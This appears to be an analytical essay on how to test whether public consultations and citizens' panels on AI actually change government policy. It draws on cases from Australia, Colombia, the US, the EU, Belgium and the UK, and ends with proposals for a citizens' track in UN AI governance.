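A review should separate the changes officials made in response to participants from what they had already planned. Suppose participants make 20 requests, of which 12 are already in the draft. Officials then add five and refuse three. Only eight requests could have changed the draft, and five of them did. The city could still truthfully announce that the contract meets 17 of the 20 requests, or 85%, but that figure includes the 12 that were already in the draft. The panel's support may have stopped officials from deleting some of those 12 later, though showing that would take separate evidence, such as an email proposing a deletion.

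A simple count also gives a clearer heading the same weight as a rule on stopping payments. To address this, participants could mark their five most important requests before officials reply.

The effect of some participation exercises can't be traced at all. Allegheny County published no list of what families asked for on its Hello Baby programme, and there was no particular decision that the UK People's Panel's recommendations could have changed.

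An outsider should ask for these papers, under freedom of information law if necessary:

- the tender and contract, with dates, to see what officials could still change;
- the last draft before the exercise and every draft after it;
- the invitation, the briefing pack, and the list of experts with the names of those who chose them;
- submissions, transcripts and vote counts, without personal details;
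- minutes and emails from the weeks when officials decided what to adopt;
- the written response, with the official responsible for each promised change.

The draft contract from before the public participation exercise is the most useful document for checking whether participation changed the assessment, because without it officials can describe anything in the final contract as a response to the public.

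Several signs suggest an empty exercise, but each can have a harmless explanation.

| Warning sign | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Officials signed the contract before the exercise began | The contract lets the city leave or change the terms |
| Officials publish the final text days after comments close | They received few comments and read them as they arrived |
| Officials say they listened but name no change | They will publish a detailed response later |
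| The summary contains no objections to the system itself | Nobody objected, which the transcripts can confirm |
| Every recommendation matches existing policy | The public agrees with the policy |
| Organisers bring in more favourable experts halfway through | The earlier experts had left out important facts |

### Three governments that asked for comments

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, applied a similar test to calls for public comment on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They sorted the respondents into groups and examined how each government publicised its call, what background material it provided, and what evidence it gave that it had used the comments. The American call was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

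| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | National AI roadmap | Open-weight models |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 public | 73 | 326 |
| Individuals | 36% | 1% | 74% |
| Companies | 24% | 25% | 9% |
| Universities and think tanks | 15% | 58% | 8% |
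| Non-profits | 14% | 4% | 5% |

Colombia's form asked individual respondents which sector they worked in, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others, but they still show that academics dominated. The Colombian ministry released its draft two days before the call opened and didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent reported difficulty finding it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

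Aaronson and Moreno stress that less than 1% of each population responded. But 1% is a harsh standard, since few written consultations come close to it and a panel of 40 people can be useful without reaching it. The narrow range of respondents is a bigger problem. Australia did the most to widen that range, with a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables that drew 549 participants in total, although the government didn't publish who they were.

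Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had carefully analysed the responses and incorporated relevant contributions. Six days is long enough to read 73 forms, so the speed alone is weak evidence that the ministry ignored them. But Aaronson and Moreno found that the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and didn't highlight any changes that came from the consultation.

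In the United States, six days before the comment period ended, the head of the NTIA said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns". According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency acknowledged the consultation in its July 2024 report but didn't show how the comments had influenced the report.

Australia published an interim response in January 2024 that matched concerns with actions. The actions included a temporary expert group that worked on designing rules for AI until September 2024, and a commitment to explore a permanent advisory body. Region (2026), a Canberra news site, reported that the government had scrapped a promised AI advisory body. Anyone tracing the submissions would need to check whether this was the permanent body mentioned in the interim response.

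Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but that none was "responsive". This seems too severe on Australia, which at least linked its expert group to what people had asked for. But the government might have appointed the group even without the submissions, because it was under pressure during the consultation from a royal commission's report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts.

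### The charge of "citizenwashing"

Written consultations mostly attract people who already follow the subject. The EU's citizens' panels avoid this problem by choosing members by lottery, but Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that two of these panels served mainly to make existing policy look democratic. "Citizenwashing" means making the public appear to have a part in a decision without seriously considering its input.

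Two researchers studied the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds, which brought together 150 people from across the EU, and the Belgian panel on AI. Both attended all three sessions of each panel. They took field notes, interviewed organisers, and talked to participants and moderators. They also classified the experts by type of employer and grouped the recommendations by theme.

The Commission asked its panel what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", but not whether to develop them. Commission staff were the largest group of experts, followed by academics, then company representatives and IT consultants. Organisers showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault about its industrial metaverse, with no critical view to balance it. In the last working session, one participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. Of the panel's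 23 recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

In Belgium, the organisers changed the experts for the final weekend because they thought participants had been too critical of AI. A moderator also cut off a participant who had asked why a discussion of AI in warfare left out Israel. Petit and Oleart found no trade unions or critical digital rights groups among the more than 40 experts.

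This is good evidence about how the organisers ran the panels, because the researchers attended them. It is weaker evidence that the organisers' choices determined the results, since nobody ran a second panel with a different question and other experts. Petit and Oleart infer that big technology companies influenced the recommendations because these resemble policies the companies had lobbied on, but they don't trace any recommendation back to a company. The Belgian panel also proposed a "polluter pays" rule for AI's energy use, which doesn't fit easily with an industry-friendly result. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretation is partly subjective, that they could follow only the French-speaking groups in Belgium, and that agreement with existing policy isn't a fault in itself.

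The European Commission's *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action* says the panel's 23 recommendations "directly inspired" its strategy on virtual worlds, and names initiatives including a toolbox for users, research on health effects and the EU's digital identity wallet. The wallet is a poor example because the Commission proposed it in June 2021, more than a year and a half before the panel met. An outsider could credit the panel with the others only after checking the Commission's plans from before February 2023.

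*Virtual worlds for everyone*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, stresses that the Commission attached a citizens' report to its proposal and held a feedback event for participants in February 2024. Publishing the recommendations, which many organisers don't do, lets readers trace any influence on the strategy. But Petit and Oleart read the strategy and found that the Commission mostly kept the panel's input separate and cited it where it supported points the Commission was already making.

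The Ecologic Institute, a German environmental think tank, found the same difficulty in the climate and energy recommendations of the EU's 2021–22 panels. Existing policy already covered many of them, and many others were too vague to have an effect. Supporters can reply that the panels had other purposes. Giving people a say on what they expect from the EU doesn't require changing a policy, and Technopolis Group, which evaluated the same series in its *Study on the Citizens’ Panels*, judged that the series had succeeded in giving people that say.

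According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, about 150 people finished another set of 23 recommendations on 22 November 2026, with AI among the main topics. This is a new opportunity to test the panels' influence, because anyone who saves the Commission's current plans now can later see which recommendations were new.

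### What reached the UK's transparency standard

The evidence of influence is better for a much smaller exercise. In spring 2021 two UK government bodies, the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), wanted to know what public bodies should publish about the algorithms they use. The research company BritainThinks recruited 36 people for the work, of whom 32 finished (*Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, 2021). The group was diverse but not representative. A third had recent experience of automated parking systems, video job interviews, or the police or courts.

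The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reports that participants spent more than five hours on the project over three weeks. They discussed parking, recruitment and policing, and then designed sample notices. They wanted public bodies to publish everything but expected to read very little of it themselves unless something went wrong, so they divided the information into two tiers.

Five months after the BritainThinks report, the government published its Algorithmic Transparency Standard. The Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) credits the study with recommending two tiers. The first version matched some of the participants' requests but not others.

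| What participants asked for | What officials adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short account of what the algorithm does and why, with a way to ask questions | A tier 1 summary of how and why, with directions to more information | Adopted |
| Full details on demand, including data, human oversight and risks | A tier 2 record that covers these | Adopted, though experts had been asked too |
| A central website | Publication on GOV.UK | Adopted |
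| Direct notice to people affected by high-risk uses | A tier 1 summary for non-experts, on the same website | Missing |

The last row matters most. Participants had divided the information by how it would reach people. Those affected by a high-risk algorithm would be actively given tier 1, such as by a letter or a sign, while people could look up tier 2 themselves. Officials divided it by audience, with tier 1 for general readers and tier 2 for specialists. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), which the government last updated in May 2025, keeps this division, with one summary sheet and eight more detailed ones. Neither the announcement nor the template's introduction mentions notifying affected people, and the announcement gives no reason for the change. Officials may have thought that data protection law, which already requires notice of some automated decisions,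 was enough.

The change probably weakened the standard. BritainThinks had concluded that publication alone was unlikely to increase public knowledge or trust much, because few people would know to look for the information. If an algorithm selects a benefits claimant for a fraud check, the claimant is still unlikely to search a government website for a record of it.

Even the successful rows need some caution, because officials had already held workshops with experts before the public sessions. In Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom*, officials say they had a shortlist of categories and were weighing depth against accessibility before they decided to consult the public. Privacy notices with a short layer and a longer one were also common by then. The public's most likely contribution was therefore to persuade officials to use two tiers,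 rather than to decide what information to include.

Making the standard compulsory seems to have increased its use more than designing it well did. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 published records as of May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months and only six from before then, when use was mostly voluntary. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a total of 125 in 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says the service evaluated in March 2026 whether the records increase public understanding and trust, but gives no results.

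### Why influence is hard to prove

The British case is unusually well documented, but there is still some doubt about whether the 36 participants changed the standard, because no other team wrote one without hearing from them. Most exercises lack such a comparison. Participants also often ask for things officials already plan to do, so a policy that matches a request may show only that the participants and officials agreed.

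Other effects come late or indirectly. An official who hears a claimant describe three weeks without income may write a different contract two years later, in another department, without citing the exercise. The Joint Research Centre's *Making a difference to policy, institutions and society*, a report from the European Commission's research service, suggests that studies may underestimate participation's effect on policy for this reason. This is possible, but organisers can't use it to excuse every exercise that has no visible effect. Organisers who expect a late effect should say in advance what it would look like and when to check for it.

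A few study designs would give clearer answers. The cheapest is a sealed draft. Before the exercise, officials write the assessment they would adopt that day and give it to an outside body, which later compares it with the final version. Officials could weaken the draft to make participation look effective, so the outside body should also compare the draft with contracts from similar cities.

A stronger design needs several deployers. Suppose 20 councils plan to buy the same fraud software, and a lottery chooses ten to hold a claimants' panel before they sign. The others hold theirs before renewal, so nobody loses the chance to take part. Reviewers who don't know which councils held early panels then read all 20 contracts. If seven of the ten early councils require a conversation before a payment stops, and only two of the others do, the panels probably made a difference. Chance alone would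 produce a gap at least that large in either direction about 7% of the time, so a study with 40 councils would give stronger evidence. The councils would also have to avoid copying one another's contracts, which is difficult when they share a vendor.

When researchers have only one case, they can look for evidence that would be unlikely if participants had no influence, such as an internal email in which an official gives the panel as the reason for a costly change. A press release thanking the panel is not good evidence, since officials would issue one whether or not the panel had changed anything.

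A changed contract may not help anyone, so researchers should also compare what happens to people, for example how many honest claimants lose a payment in the councils with early panels and in the others.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to require written responses. The city could promise in the invitation to answer every panel condition within 60 days, stating whether it has accepted the condition, had already planned it or has rejected it, with a reason and a named official. At three hours each, 20 conditions would take about 60 hours of staff time. Answering Australia's 510 submissions individually would take 255 hours at half an hour each, so a larger consultation should group identical requests and let people look up the answer to theirs. Officials can meet this requirement with stock phrases, but that is harder if each answer must cite the paragraph that changed.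 The city would also have to overcome a lot of distrust. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

A standing panel can keep following up after a one-off exercise would have ended. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community created a permanent citizens' council of 24 people, chosen by lot from among former panel members. The council sets topics for new citizens' assemblies and monitors what politicians do with the results, and politicians must explain why they reject any recommendation. A similar body could monitor all of a city's AI systems. It would need permanent staff, and its members would need to rotate so that they don't become too close to the officials they monitor. Petit and Oleart's criticism also applies, because a permanent panel with a badly chosen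 question or one-sided experts would repeat the fault every year.

A city that can't afford a standing panel could pay a few members to come back. Paying four members €100 a day for two days each to check the city's promises during the first year would cost €800 in fees. The members could read the contract and question the officials responsible, but they would need the auditor's results to tell whether the software's error rates were accurate.

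Independent evaluation costs more but can cover the whole process. The evaluator should start before the exercise, see every draft, and have the right to publish without the organiser's approval. Asking organisers to judge their own work is a weak substitute. Dunlop, Kozarev and colleagues (2025), also at the Joint Research Centre, surveyed public administrations. The administrations named political commitment and publicity as the main causes of impact, which is plausible, but they have a reason to judge exercises they paid for favourably. They also frequently mentioned citizens' frustration with slow follow-up. Money for outside evaluation exists, at least in the EU. Petit and Oleart count more than €25 million for nine research projects on deliberative democracy launched between 2023 and 2025.

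### A citizens' track in international AI governance

All these remedies depend on an authority that can act on what people say. International AI policy has no such authority, and campaigners have proposed ways to connect the public with the meetings where governments discuss that policy. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) announced a white paper on 6 July 2026, timed for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The white paper calls for a "citizens' track", a permanent route for public deliberation into international talks, which follows a similar track in climate negotiations.

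Under the proposal, communities would hold their own assemblies on AI, and governments would create "docking points" in international meetings, where officials have to hear and consider the results. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks political leaders to commit to these docking points and funders to pay for both the local assemblies and the institutions that connect them. Accountability would come partly from organised public pressure and audits by communities. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), campaigners urged the UN to use the Dialogue to respond to people around the world who want to be included in the debate.

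The evidence that ordinary people can take part in discussions of technical, global decisions is stronger than the evidence that governments change their decisions afterwards, although the white paper's summary describes the evidence for participation as clear. Supporters of the campaign also have an interest in its success. The Citizens' Track on AI website lists as a supporter Missions Publiques, the consultancy that organised both of the panels Petit and Oleart criticise. In September 2026 the campaign was still designing a toolkit for the community assemblies.

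Landemore proposes a faster plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would begin by using their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, which could produce a draft set of global principles within months. Online discussions between people would then improve the draft, and local and national assemblies would lead to a global assembly that could replace it. She accepts that the chatbots' users wouldn't represent humanity, that the models' values differ from those of most societies, and that a few companies would control the process.

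That last weakness has already appeared on a smaller scale. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, which funded ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, and writes that it fell far short of what the company's reach allowed. Anthropic showed in a 2023 experiment that it could train a model on principles from the public, but she notes that the company wrote its January 2026 constitution with a small internal team, outside experts and the model itself. Under her plan, the UN would convene the final assembly, partly to stop companies from owning the result.

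DemocracyNext objects that no global public authority has the "teeth" to enforce a global assembly's decisions, and prefers local and regional assemblies, along with assemblies on EU policy. Landemore answers that global principles could gain force over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because ignoring them would damage governments' reputations. That might work for broad principles, but it is too slow to help someone who loses a benefit payment next year.

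The UN process may not be ready for a citizens' track either. In *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups, complains of a "glaring lack of clarity" about the Dialogue's purpose. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the official summary of the July meeting includes "multistakeholder engagement" among its main themes. In UN practice that usually means engaging companies, experts and organised civil society, so it doesn't give citizens' assemblies a way into the process.

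The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. If the campaigners deliver their assemblies' requests before governments circulate a first draft of any conclusions, and publish both texts, outsiders can trace what the governments did with each request.
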